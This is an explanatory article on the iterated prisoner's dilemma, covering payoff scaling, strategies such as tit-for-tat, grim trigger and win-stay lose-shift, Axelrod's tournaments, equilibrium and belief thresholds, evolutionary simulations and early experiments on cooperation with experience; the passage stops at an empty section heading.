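# Reciprocity strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat, forgiveness and relentless defection in experiments

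## The repeated game and the main strategies

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. In any single round each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other one does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Because the game is repeated, a player can base the next move on what the partner did before, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists therefore use the game to study reciprocity. Theorists have proposed many rules for playing it, of which tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) is the best known. Experiments test which of these rules people follow when they play for money, and the results depend a good deal on the method used to identify the rules.

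Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the prison story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Confessing corresponds to defection, and staying silent corresponds to cooperation.

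### Payoffs and their scaling

Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. When only one player defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The usual definition has two conditions:

T > R > P > S  and  2R > T + S

Defecting earns a player more than cooperating does, both against a cooperator (because T exceeds R) and against a defector (because P exceeds S). But two players who both defect earn less than two who both cooperate, because R exceeds P. The condition that 2R exceeds T + S matters only when the game is repeated. Without it, two players could earn at least as much by taking turns defecting as by cooperating in every round.

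The standard example has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Players who take turns defecting average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 points from steady cooperation. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) point out in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that these numbers have no special theoretical standing; they became a baseline because Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used them in an influential 1981 article.

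Different experiments use different payoffs, so researchers rescale them. They subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual cooperation then pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and two numbers describe everything that remains:

g = (T − R)/(R − P)  and  ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P)

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the standard example, g = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and ℓ = (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting on a cooperator therefore adds as much to a player's payoff as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, while cooperating with a defector loses half that amount. A player who is confident that the partner will cooperate needs to consider only g, but one who fears defection has to consider ℓ.

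Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this scaling to compare 32 experimental treatments, with g ranging from 0.09 to 2.57 and ℓ from 0.11 to 8. The comparison assumes that people respond only to relative payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this by adding the original scale of the payoffs to their statistical model of first-round choices, and found no significant effect. Rossetti and Hilbe caution that people are known to react to negative numbers as such, so a game may feel different when the sucker's payoff is a visible loss than when it is zero.

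Many experiments use a simpler version, the donation game. Cooperating means paying a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and defecting means doing nothing. This gives R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, and therefore

g = ℓ = c/(b − c)

In one treatment of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber let subjects give up 2 points so that their partner gained 8, which made g and ℓ both one third. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, both rose to 2. The benefit-to-cost ratio alone therefore ranks all donation games by how much they favour cooperation. But because the temptation to exploit and the risk of being exploited always change together in these games, researchers cannot separate their effects in an experiment of this kind.

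### Rounds, matches and how a match ends

A round is one play of the prisoner's dilemma, and a match, often called a supergame, is a whole repeated game with the same partner. In a typical session, subjects play a series of matches, each with a new partner.

If both players know that a match will last exactly ten rounds, a well-known argument implies that they should defect in every round. No round follows round 10, so both should defect in it. Since both will defect in round 10 whatever happened earlier, neither can use it to reward or punish a move made in round 9, so both should defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

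A random end removes the starting point of this argument. After every round a chance device decides whether the match continues, and the players know the probability, written δ and called the continuation probability. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. Round 1 always takes place, round 2 takes place with probability δ, round 3 with probability δ², and so on, so the expected length is

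1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

The average match lasts 2 rounds at δ = 1/2, 4 rounds at δ = 3/4 and 8 rounds at δ = 7/8, but individual matches vary widely in length. At δ = 3/4, a quarter of all matches end after a single round, while one in ten lasts more than eight. However long a match has already run, the players can expect as many further rounds as they could at the start.

Subjects seem to understand fairly well how long a repeated game is likely to last. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a 2005 experiment in which Dal Bó asked subjects for the expected number of rounds. The average guesses were 1.96 when the continuation probability δ was 1/2 and 3.81 when it was 3/4, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

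Theorists often describe an "infinitely repeated" game in which players discount the future, valuing a point in the next round at δ times a point now. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that for players who maximise expected utility, this is strategically equivalent to a game that continues after each round with probability δ. Papers about matches of four or eight rounds can therefore use the word "infinitely" in their titles.

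### Strategies as small machines

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after every possible history of a match, including histories that never occur. The number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. In a two-round match, each player has five decision points, the opening and one after each of the four possible results of round 1, which makes 2⁵ = 32 strategies even without the use of chance. A three-round match has 21 decision points and more than two million strategies. Researchers therefore concentrate on a handful of simple ones.

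Each strategy can be pictured as a machine with a few internal states. The state determines the move, and the result of the round determines the next state. Rossetti and Hilbe compare the states to moods, such as satisfied or angry.

*Always defect* and *always cooperate* each have a single state. *Tit-for-tat* has a cooperating state and a defecting state, and the partner's latest move determines which comes next. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* follows the same rule but starts in the defecting state. *Grim trigger* also has two states, but once either player has defected, a grim player defects for the rest of the match. *Tit-for-two-tats* has three states. One defection by the partner moves the player from the calm state to a warned state, in which the player still cooperates. A second defection in a row moves the player to a punishing state, and any cooperation by the partner returns the player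 to the calm state.

*Win-stay lose-shift*, the least intuitive strategy of the group, is to cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round and defect otherwise. Equivalently, a player repeats a move that earned T or R (a win) and switches after earning P or S (a loss), which gives the strategy its name. Oddly, this means that a player cooperates right after mutual defection.

Two further rules use chance. *Generous tit-for-tat* is tit-for-tat, except that the player overlooks each defection with a fixed probability q. Under *semi-grim*, which Breitmoser (2013) described in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, the player cooperates with high probability after mutual cooperation (about 0.9 in Breitmoser's paper), with low probability after mutual defection (about 0.1), and with an intermediate probability when only one player cooperated (about 0.3). This intermediate probability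 is the same for both players, whereas under tit-for-tat the player who cooperated would always defect next and the player who defected would always cooperate.

Backhaus and Breitmoser distinguish two ways a player can use chance. A player with a mixed strategy picks a rule at random before the match and follows it throughout. A player with a behaviour strategy, such as semi-grim or generous tit-for-tat, makes random choices during the match. A rule that involves no chance is a pure strategy.

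| Strategy | First move | What triggers punishment | How long punishment lasts | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Nothing | No punishment | None |
| Always defect | Defect | No trigger; defects regardless | Every round | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Partner defected last round | Until the partner cooperates | Partner's last move |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Defect | Partner defected last round | Until the partner cooperates | Partner's last move |
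| Grim trigger | Cooperate | One defection by either player | Rest of the match | Whether anyone has ever defected |
| Lenient grim trigger | Cooperate | Two rounds in a row with a defection by either player | Rest of the match | Whether such a pair of rounds has ever occurred |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperate | Partner defected twice in a row | Until the partner cooperates | Partner's last two moves |
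| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Partner defected last round, with probability 1 − q | Until the partner cooperates or chance lets a defection pass | Partner's last move |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | The two moves differed last round | Until both make the same move | Both players' last moves |
| Semi-grim | Left open | A mixed result or mutual defection lowers the chance of cooperation | Varies by chance | Both players' last moves |

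Accounts of grim trigger differ on how much history the rule needs. Fudenberg and colleagues describe it as having two states but arbitrarily long memory, because a defection in round 1 still counts in round 50. Rossetti and Hilbe list its memory as one round. One round is enough as long as a grim player makes no mistakes, because "cooperate only if both cooperated last round" then produces the same moves: after one defection, the players never both cooperate again. When players can make mistakes, the two versions can produce different moves. Two players who both cooperated by accident in the same round would resume cooperating under the one-round version but keep defecting under the long-memory version.

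### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "nice" or "tough" play often conflate four separate questions: whether a rule is conditional, whether it ever defects without provocation, whether it is lenient and whether it is forgiving.

Grim trigger is a conditional rule because its next move depends on what has happened, whereas always defect is unconditional. Once the partner defects, both prescribe defection until the match ends. With a steady cooperator, however, a grim player cooperates to the last round, while a player who always defects exploits that partner from the beginning. With the standard payoffs, two grim players earn 30 points each over ten rounds, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When a grim player meets a player who always defects, the grim player earns 9 and the defector 14.

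Whether a strategy can defect first is separate from whether it is conditional. Suspicious tit-for-tat is conditional, but it opens with an unprovoked defection. Against a partner who never cooperates, it makes the same moves as always defect, so an observer can tell the two apart only if the partner cooperates at some point.

Fudenberg and colleagues call a player lenient if they don't retaliate against a first defection, and forgiving if they are willing to cooperate again after punishing a partner. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it punishes a defection immediately and stops as soon as the partner cooperates. Lenient grim trigger is lenient but not forgiving, since it ignores a single round of defection but never cooperates again after two in a row. Tit-for-two-tats is both lenient and forgiving, and ordinary grim trigger is neither.

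A player who looks only at the last round cannot tell a first defection from a second, so a pure strategy that is lenient but still punishes some defections must consider at least the last two rounds. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this requirement by forgiving defections at random, so it sometimes punishes a first defection and sometimes excuses a fifth.

Win-stay lose-shift fits the scheme awkwardly. It is forgiving, but only after mutual defection. Against someone who always defects, a player using it cooperates every second round and gets the sucker's payoff each time. Against someone who always cooperates, a player who defects even by accident keeps defecting, because the temptation payoff counts as a win.

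### What one mistaken defection does

Most of these differences stay hidden as long as everyone cooperates. Two players who cooperate in every round might both be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always cooperate, and Rossetti and Hilbe note that errors help researchers tell these strategies apart. Suppose Anna and Ben follow the same rule and cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, but Anna defects by mistake in round 3. In the table below, the first letter is Anna's move and the second is Ben's, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The last column adds up the standard payoffs. Without the mistake, each player would have earned 15.

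| Rule both players follow | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Points, Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C | C D | D C | C D | D C | 15 and 10 |
| Grim trigger | D C | D D | D D | D D | D D | 9 and 4 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D C | D D | C C | C C | C C | 15 and 10 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D C | C C | C C | C C | C C | 17 and 12 |

Under tit-for-tat, in round 4 Ben copies Anna's defection while Anna copies Ben's cooperation. They then keep swapping roles, because each correctly copies the other's last move. Only another mistake ends the pattern. Full cooperation returns if the player due to defect cooperates instead, but if the player due to cooperate defects, both are stuck in mutual defection.

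Grim trigger has no such echo, because cooperation is simply over from round 4. (Some papers define the rule as reacting only to the partner's defections. Anna would then still cooperate in round 4, and the collapse would be complete one round later.)

Two players using win-stay lose-shift return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. In round 4 Anna repeats the defection that just earned her 5 points, and Ben abandons the cooperation that earned him nothing. Each earns 1 point, counts it as a loss and switches back to cooperation. From round 3 to round 7 the pair earns 25 points in total, the same as the tit-for-tat pair. It pulls ahead from round 8, because mutual cooperation earns a pair 6 points a round, while the alternating defections of tit-for-tat earn only 5.

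With generous tit-for-tat, the echo ends when a player happens to overlook a defection. If each player overlooks one defection in three, the probability that retaliation is still going on in round 7 is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. Two semi-grim players are less likely to return to cooperation at first. With Breitmoser's approximate values, each cooperates in round 4 with probability 0.3, so the chance that both cooperate is only 9 per cent and the chance that both defect is 49 per cent.

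Tit-for-two-tats does best here because Ben doesn't retaliate after a single defection. But he also wouldn't retaliate if Anna had defected deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a strategy that alternates between defection and cooperation, so it never defects twice in a row. Against tit-for-two-tats, this strategy earns an average of 4 points a round, more than it would by always cooperating, while the lenient partner averages 1.5.

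## What theory and computer tournaments predict

Tit-for-two-tats scores well against a partner who defects by accident but badly against one who deliberately alternates between cooperating and defecting. Every strategy's score depends to some degree on the partners it meets. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies as computer programs and ran a tournament among them to find out which do well against a varied field.

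### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament had 14 entries, all from researchers who had studied the game. Every program played exactly 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Under the tournament's standard payoffs, two programs that cooperated throughout would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won, as Axelrod (1984) recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it.

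Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any of its partners. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it finishes each match either level or one unanswered defection behind. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table. The eight entries that never defected first, which Axelrod called "nice", took the first eight places, with averages from 472 points a match up to tit-for-tat's 504. The ninth entry averaged 401. Nice programs earned close to 600 points whenever they met each other, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages considerably.

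The order among the nice programs depended mostly on how they dealt with the programs that weren't nice. One of these, Downing, estimated how its partner responded to each move and then chose the move that seemed likely to score best. It started from a pessimistic guess, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat punished these defections and then went back to cooperating, so Downing's estimates soon favoured cooperation, and tit-for-tat earned 597 points from the match. Grim trigger, also an entry, never went back to cooperating and earned 207. Against the random program, grim trigger did better, with 598 points to tit-for-tat's 441, because cooperating gains you nothing when your partner's moves don't depend on yours.

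Attempts to exploit others a little usually failed. Joss played tit-for-tat, except that one time in ten it defected after its partner had cooperated. In a match against tit-for-tat that Axelrod describes move by move, Joss first defected unprovoked in round 6. The two then took turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single mistake. Joss defected unprovoked again in round 25, and from then on both players defected every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

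Axelrod found three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, which he had sent to prospective contestants as a sample. He concluded that the contestants had been too quick to punish. He then circulated his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament.

This time Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries, and players did not know how long a match would last. The rules set a continuation probability of δ = 0.99654, which gives an expected length of 289 rounds. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit-for-tat won again, and only Anatol Rapoport had submitted it, although every contestant could have read about its earlier win.

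The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, which came 24th. The field now contained programs designed to find and exploit lenient partners. Tester, for example, defected in round 1 to test its partner's response. If the partner retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, then alternated between defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected twice in a row. But Tester came only 46th, because many other partners punished it.

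Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. By "forgiving" he meant any readiness to cooperate after a partner has defected, which includes both what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency and what they call forgiveness. The evidence for niceness is strong, since fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. The evidence for retaliation is that some programs exploited easygoing partners. The evidence for clarity is weaker. Axelrod argued that a partner who recognises tit-for-tat will see that cooperating brings better results, but short programs did no better on average than long ones.

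### Different opponents, different winners

Rapoport and colleagues rescored the first tournament in other ways. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for every possible division. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these two-stage tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence against tit-for-tat than it seems, because when the eight nice programs met each other, every score was between 594 and 602, so a few points decided a final between them. Rapoport and colleagues also counted how many partners each program outscored, and tit-for-tat came last. But a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma wants to earn as much as possible, not to outscore the partner.

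In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made a more direct check by rerunning the tournament with the surviving code of the original programs. Some programs make random choices, so the result varies from run to run. Over 25,000 runs, tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the time and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the partner seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and with different random choices Borufsen's program might have won.

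Tit-for-tat usually won as long as the original entries made up most of the field. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies in every possible combination, it still won about 60 to 85 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the makeup of the field, since many contestants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat and the average rate of cooperation was 75 per cent. When they instead put the original programs into a field of 272 strategies, the best of the originals, Borufsen's, came 16th.

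Mistakes changed the ranking too. When each move in the original field had a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program, now tenth, finished ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues make the fair point that many contestants would have written different programs if the rules had included noise.

In the largest comparison, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had noise, and some had a random end. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. In those with a fixed length and no noise, ten of the top fifteen strategies were programs that algorithms had trained to win such contests. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes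 the method, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a program and keeps the changes that raise its score. These programs trained against opponents from the same collection, so their success is not very surprising. In tournaments with low noise, a program designed for noisy play ranked first.

Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice. They still recommend being nice when matches are long or free of noise, but they recommend retaliating readily in short matches and being more generous in noisy ones, where moves can go wrong. They also reject his suggestions that players avoid being clever and never try to earn more than their partner. In most kinds of tournament, the winning programs cooperated about as often as the average program they competed against.

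Collusion between entries can also distort tournament results. According to Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, a team from Southampton University entered a 2004 tournament with 60 programs that could recognise each other and colluded to raise the score of a chosen few. Three of the team's programs took the top places.

All these contests measure how well strategies score against a particular set of programs. They don't show which strategies people use. Contestants had time to study the game and write a rule in advance, and their rules played matches of 150 or 200 rounds. A laboratory subject may play four rounds with a stranger.

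### When cooperation can pay

Game theorists analyze incentives instead of testing strategies against a field of opponents. They ask when two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by switching strategies while the other's stays the same. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any continuation probability δ, because cooperating with a constant defector only loses ℓ. Whether cooperation can also be an equilibrium depends on δ.

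Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who does the same earns 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns 1 + g in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner never cooperates again. Grim trigger is at least as good as defecting if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g,  which means  δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the condition, since the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. Grim trigger punishes defection as severely as any strategy can, so if δ is below g/(1 + g), no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round. With the standard payoffs g is 1, so the minimum δ is 0.5.

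This condition doesn't contain ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. It assumes that each player knows the partner is playing grim trigger, and then there is no such loss to fear. A player in an experiment meets a stranger and can't know this. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain how experimenters have dealt with the uncertainty: they consider a player who must choose between grim trigger and always defect, and who expects the partner to use one of the two. The expected payoffs for the whole match are:

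| Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

If the partner plays grim trigger with probability p, the player expects p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ from grim trigger and p(1 + g) from always defect. The two are equal when p is

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ))

A player who thinks the chance of meeting a grim player is below p* does better by always defecting. The formula is easier to read in another form. Let A be the advantage of grim trigger over always defect when the partner is a grim player, so A = 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g). Then

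p* = ℓ/(ℓ + A)

The player weighs the possible loss ℓ from misplaced trust against the possible gain A from justified trust. Dal Bó and Fréchette call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defect and use it to measure how easily doubts about the partner can undermine cooperation.

Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice, or equally good, when both kinds of partner are equally likely. Putting p = 1/2 into the expected payoffs gives 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, and therefore

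δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

This threshold is always higher than g/(1 + g), because ℓ is positive. Between the two lies a range of continuation probabilities at which cooperation can be an equilibrium but is a poor bet against an unknown partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette used two games that show the difference well, both with δ = 0.75 and an expected length of four rounds:

| At δ = 0.75 | g = 2.57, ℓ = 1.86 | g = 0.09, ℓ = 0.57 |
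|---|---|---|
| Minimum δ for cooperation in equilibrium | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Minimum δ for risk-dominant cooperation | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Gain from grim trigger if the partner is a grim player (A) | 0.43 | 2.91 |
| Loss from grim trigger if the partner always defects (ℓ) | 1.86 | 0.57 |
| Belief threshold p* | 0.81 | 0.16 |

In the first game, two grim players expect 4 points each. A player who always defects against a grim player gets 3.57, so grim trigger is the better reply, and cooperation is an equilibrium. But the advantage is only 0.43, and a grim player who meets a constant defector loses 1.86, more than four times as much. If the opponent is equally likely to be either type, grim trigger earns (4 − 1.86)/2 = 1.07 on average and always defecting earns 3.57/2, or about 1.79. Grim trigger is the better choice only if the chance of meeting a grim player is at least 81 per cent. In the second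 game, a 16 per cent chance is enough, because always defecting against a grim player earns just 1.09 instead of 4, and a grim player loses little against a constant defector.

The same calculation shows how much Axelrod's setting favoured cooperation. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.99654, p* is about 0.002, so always defecting makes sense only if a player expects fewer than one partner in 500 to reciprocate. With the same payoffs and four expected rounds, p* is 0.2. Short matches also help defectors in tournaments. In the earlier version of their analysis, Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a match ending after each round take any value from 0 to 1, and always defect had the second-best median rank of all 195 strategies. This is partly because a large field contains many programs a defector can exploit, which a calculation with only two strategies leaves out.

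### Too many equilibria, and a problem with tit-for-tat

When δ is high enough to sustain cooperation, it is usually high enough to sustain many other patterns of play. This follows from the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough, or the match is likely enough to continue, any achievable average payoffs that give both players more than mutual defection can result from an equilibrium. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other defects in every third round, the standard payoffs give them averages of 2 and about 3.67 points a round. The first player still earns more than the 1 point a round from mutual defection, and so has a reason to accept this arrangement if the alternative is permanent punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity of equilibria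 "an embarrassment of riches". Players can't use the theorem to predict which of the possible outcomes will occur.

Theorists usually require an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that following the strategy is the best choice after every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least g/(1 + g). After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so defecting is the best either can do.

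Tit-for-tat almost always fails it. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and Anna defects once. Tit-for-tat now requires Ben to retaliate, which starts the usual alternation of defections. His expected payoff from it is

(1 + g − δℓ)/(1 − δ²)

If he ignores the defection instead, both players cooperate from then on and he gets 1/(1 − δ). In the game with g = 0.09 and ℓ = 0.57, he earns about 1.5 points by retaliating and 4 by forgiving, so he would rather not carry out the punishment that tit-for-tat prescribes.

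Raising the reward for retaliation doesn't solve the problem. Before anyone has defected, Anna faces the same choice from the other side: she can start the alternating sequence herself by defecting, or keep cooperating. If Ben would gain by retaliating, then Anna would gain by defecting in the first place. Tit-for-tat could satisfy both players only if the two payoffs were exactly equal, which happens when δ = g/(1 + ℓ). (The corresponding condition after mutual defection narrows this further, to games in which g and ℓ are also equal.)

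In the game with g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, a player who alternates defection and cooperation against a tit-for-tat partner earns about 5 points over the match, compared with 4 for steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat therefore can't sustain cooperation in this game, because it forgives each defection after one round of cooperation and the player can then defect again. Grim trigger can sustain it, because it never cooperates again once the other player has defected.

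The belief threshold is the same for tit-for-tat as for grim trigger. The two strategies make the same moves against a partner who always defects and against one who never defects first, so swapping them leaves the payoff table unchanged. The threshold therefore helps to predict whether people cooperate, but not which conditional strategy cooperators use.

### Simulated evolution with mistakes

Evolutionary game theorists ask which strategies would spread in a population. In a typical simulation, strategies play repeated games against each other, and those that score above average become more common in the next generation. Players may make occasional mistakes, which lower tit-for-tat's score against itself. However rare the mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players in a long enough match spend only a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating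 retaliation. With the standard payoffs, each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose by coin toss.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published an influential evolutionary simulation in 1992. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner had cooperated and one for after the partner had defected. At first, strategies close to always defect spread by exploiting indiscriminate cooperators. As these cooperators disappeared, a small group close to tit-for-tat began to do better, because its members cooperated with each other and gave defectors little. Once tit-for-tat had driven out the defectors, generous tit-for-tat replaced it. Generous players lose less to retaliation after a mistake, and with the defectors gone they lost almost nothing by being generous.

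The payoffs limit how generous a player can afford to be. In a long match, a constant defector earns q(1 + g) a round from a partner who overlooks each defection with probability q. This has to stay below 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, or defecting becomes attractive. A single defection must not pay either. It gains g at once, and with probability 1 − q the partner retaliates, which turns a payoff of 1 into −ℓ. The two conditions are

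q ≤ 1/(1 + g)  and  q ≤ 1 − g/(1 + ℓ)

With the standard payoffs, the limits are one half and one third, so a player should overlook at most one defection in three. The level of generosity that evolved in the simulation was close to this.

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund allowed strategies to respond to the player's own last move as well as the partner's, and let new strategies appear from time to time. Over long runs, win-stay lose-shift usually came to dominate. Two players using it recover from a mistake after a single round of mutual defection. In a population where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators do as well as anyone, so their numbers can grow by chance until there are enough for defectors to exploit. Win-stay lose-shift prevents this, unlike generous tit-for-tat, because its players keep exploiting an unconditional cooperator once they have defected by accident.

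Win-stay lose-shift does badly among constant defectors, so its success in the simulations depended on a stricter strategy such as tit-for-tat clearing the population of defectors first. It also punishes mildly. A player who defects once against a win-stay lose-shift partner and then follows the same rule earns 1 + g and then 0, instead of 1 and 1. Allowing for the chance that the match ends in between, defecting doesn't pay if

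δ ≥ g

This condition is harder to satisfy than δ ≥ g/(1 + g). If g is greater than 1, win-stay lose-shift can't sustain cooperation at any continuation probability. With the standard payoffs g is exactly 1, so the condition fails in any match that might end.

The winner of an evolutionary simulation also depends on which strategies the researcher allows. The 2020 article *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds and outcompeted the other strategies in the article's simulations under a range of conditions. Nowak and Sigmund's strategies used less memory than that.

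### Conflicting predictions

These approaches predict different behavior in the same game. When g is 2.57 and ℓ is 1.86, two of the predictions differ for any continuation probability between 0.72 and 0.82. Players who settle on the equilibrium that is best for both will cooperate, while players who think they are as likely to meet a defector as a cooperator will defect. An experimenter can also raise ℓ without changing g or δ. If cooperation falls, players are worrying about a loss that the equilibrium condition leaves out.

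The approaches also favour different conditional strategies. Grim trigger does better than tit-for-tat on subgame perfection, but tit-for-tat scored higher than grim trigger in Axelrod's first tournament, and the simulations with mistakes favour generous tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Two situations help to tell these strategies apart. After mutual defection, a player using win-stay lose-shift cooperates, while one using tit-for-tat or grim trigger defects. After a round in which the player defected and the partner cooperated, a player using tit-for-tat, generous or not, cooperates, while one using win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger defects again. If people adapt to mistakes as the simulated populations did, they should forgive more defections when they know that moves can be made by mistake.

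Programs that defected without provocation mostly did badly in the long matches of Axelrod's tournaments, but in a short match always defecting is the sensible choice for anyone who expects to meet too few reciprocators. Whether people keep playing always defect as they gain experience should then depend on the partners they meet. If half the players in a group start out as reciprocators, the group should drift towards defection in the game with a threshold of 0.81 and towards cooperation in the game with a threshold of 0.16, as players learn how the others play.

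## How cooperation and defection change with experience

Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod's tournaments, and Albert Chammah studied pairs who played many rounds together. Their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma* reported that average cooperation typically fell at first and, if play went on long enough, rose again. Few pairs matched this average, since most locked into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

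Each player kept the same partner, so this pattern could come from learning about the game or only about that partner. To find out whether experience makes people more willing to cooperate with strangers, experimenters have to give them new partners.

### From one match to many

Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, the first with a random end, gave subjects little chance to learn, because each played only one match at each of three continuation probabilities (δ). Their opponents followed a fixed strategy. In round 1, 19 per cent cooperated at δ = 0.105, 30 per cent at δ = 0.5 and 36 per cent at δ = 0.895. Cooperation rose with δ, as theory predicts, but 36 per cent is very low. With the experiment's payoffs (g = ℓ = 0.5), the belief threshold at δ = 0.895 was about 0.06, so cooperating was the better choice for anyone who expected at least one partner in 17 to reciprocate. In a 1983 follow-up,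 cooperation was lower at δ = 0.895 (29 per cent) than at δ = 0.5 (37 per cent).

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, criticised both designs. Subjects played against the experimenter instead of each other. The experimenter used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Subjects' pay also wasn't proportional to their points. In the 1978 experiment the best player won a prize, so subjects had a reason to try to outscore each other.

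For his own experiment, published in 2005, Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play up to ten paid matches under each condition. After each round, someone rolled a four-sided die in front of the group to decide whether the matches would continue. Dal Bó divided each session into a red and a blue group and paired every red player with a different blue player in each match. He ordered the pairings so that nobody's choices could affect the behaviour of anyone they would meet later. Otherwise, a subject might have cooperated in the hope that cooperation would spread through the group and eventually come back to them, which would have turned the separate matches into one large game.

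When every match lasted a single round (δ = 0), cooperation fell from 26 per cent in the first match to 5 per cent in the tenth. At δ = 0.75, cooperation began at 40 per cent, dropped below 30 per cent in the next two matches, and then moved between 33 and 54 per cent. The gap between the two conditions grew from 14 percentage points in the first match to 41 in the tenth, so most of the difference appeared only after the first match.

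Dal Bó also compared two games that differed only slightly in their payoffs. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.54 in the first game and at least 0.45 in the second, so at δ = 0.5 only the second allows it. At that δ, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first game and 19 per cent in the second. Risk dominance can't explain the difference, because cooperation becomes risk-dominant at δ = 2/3 in both games. Subjects seem to have responded to whether cooperation could be an equilibrium, although 19 per cent is still low.

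### Six games over long sessions

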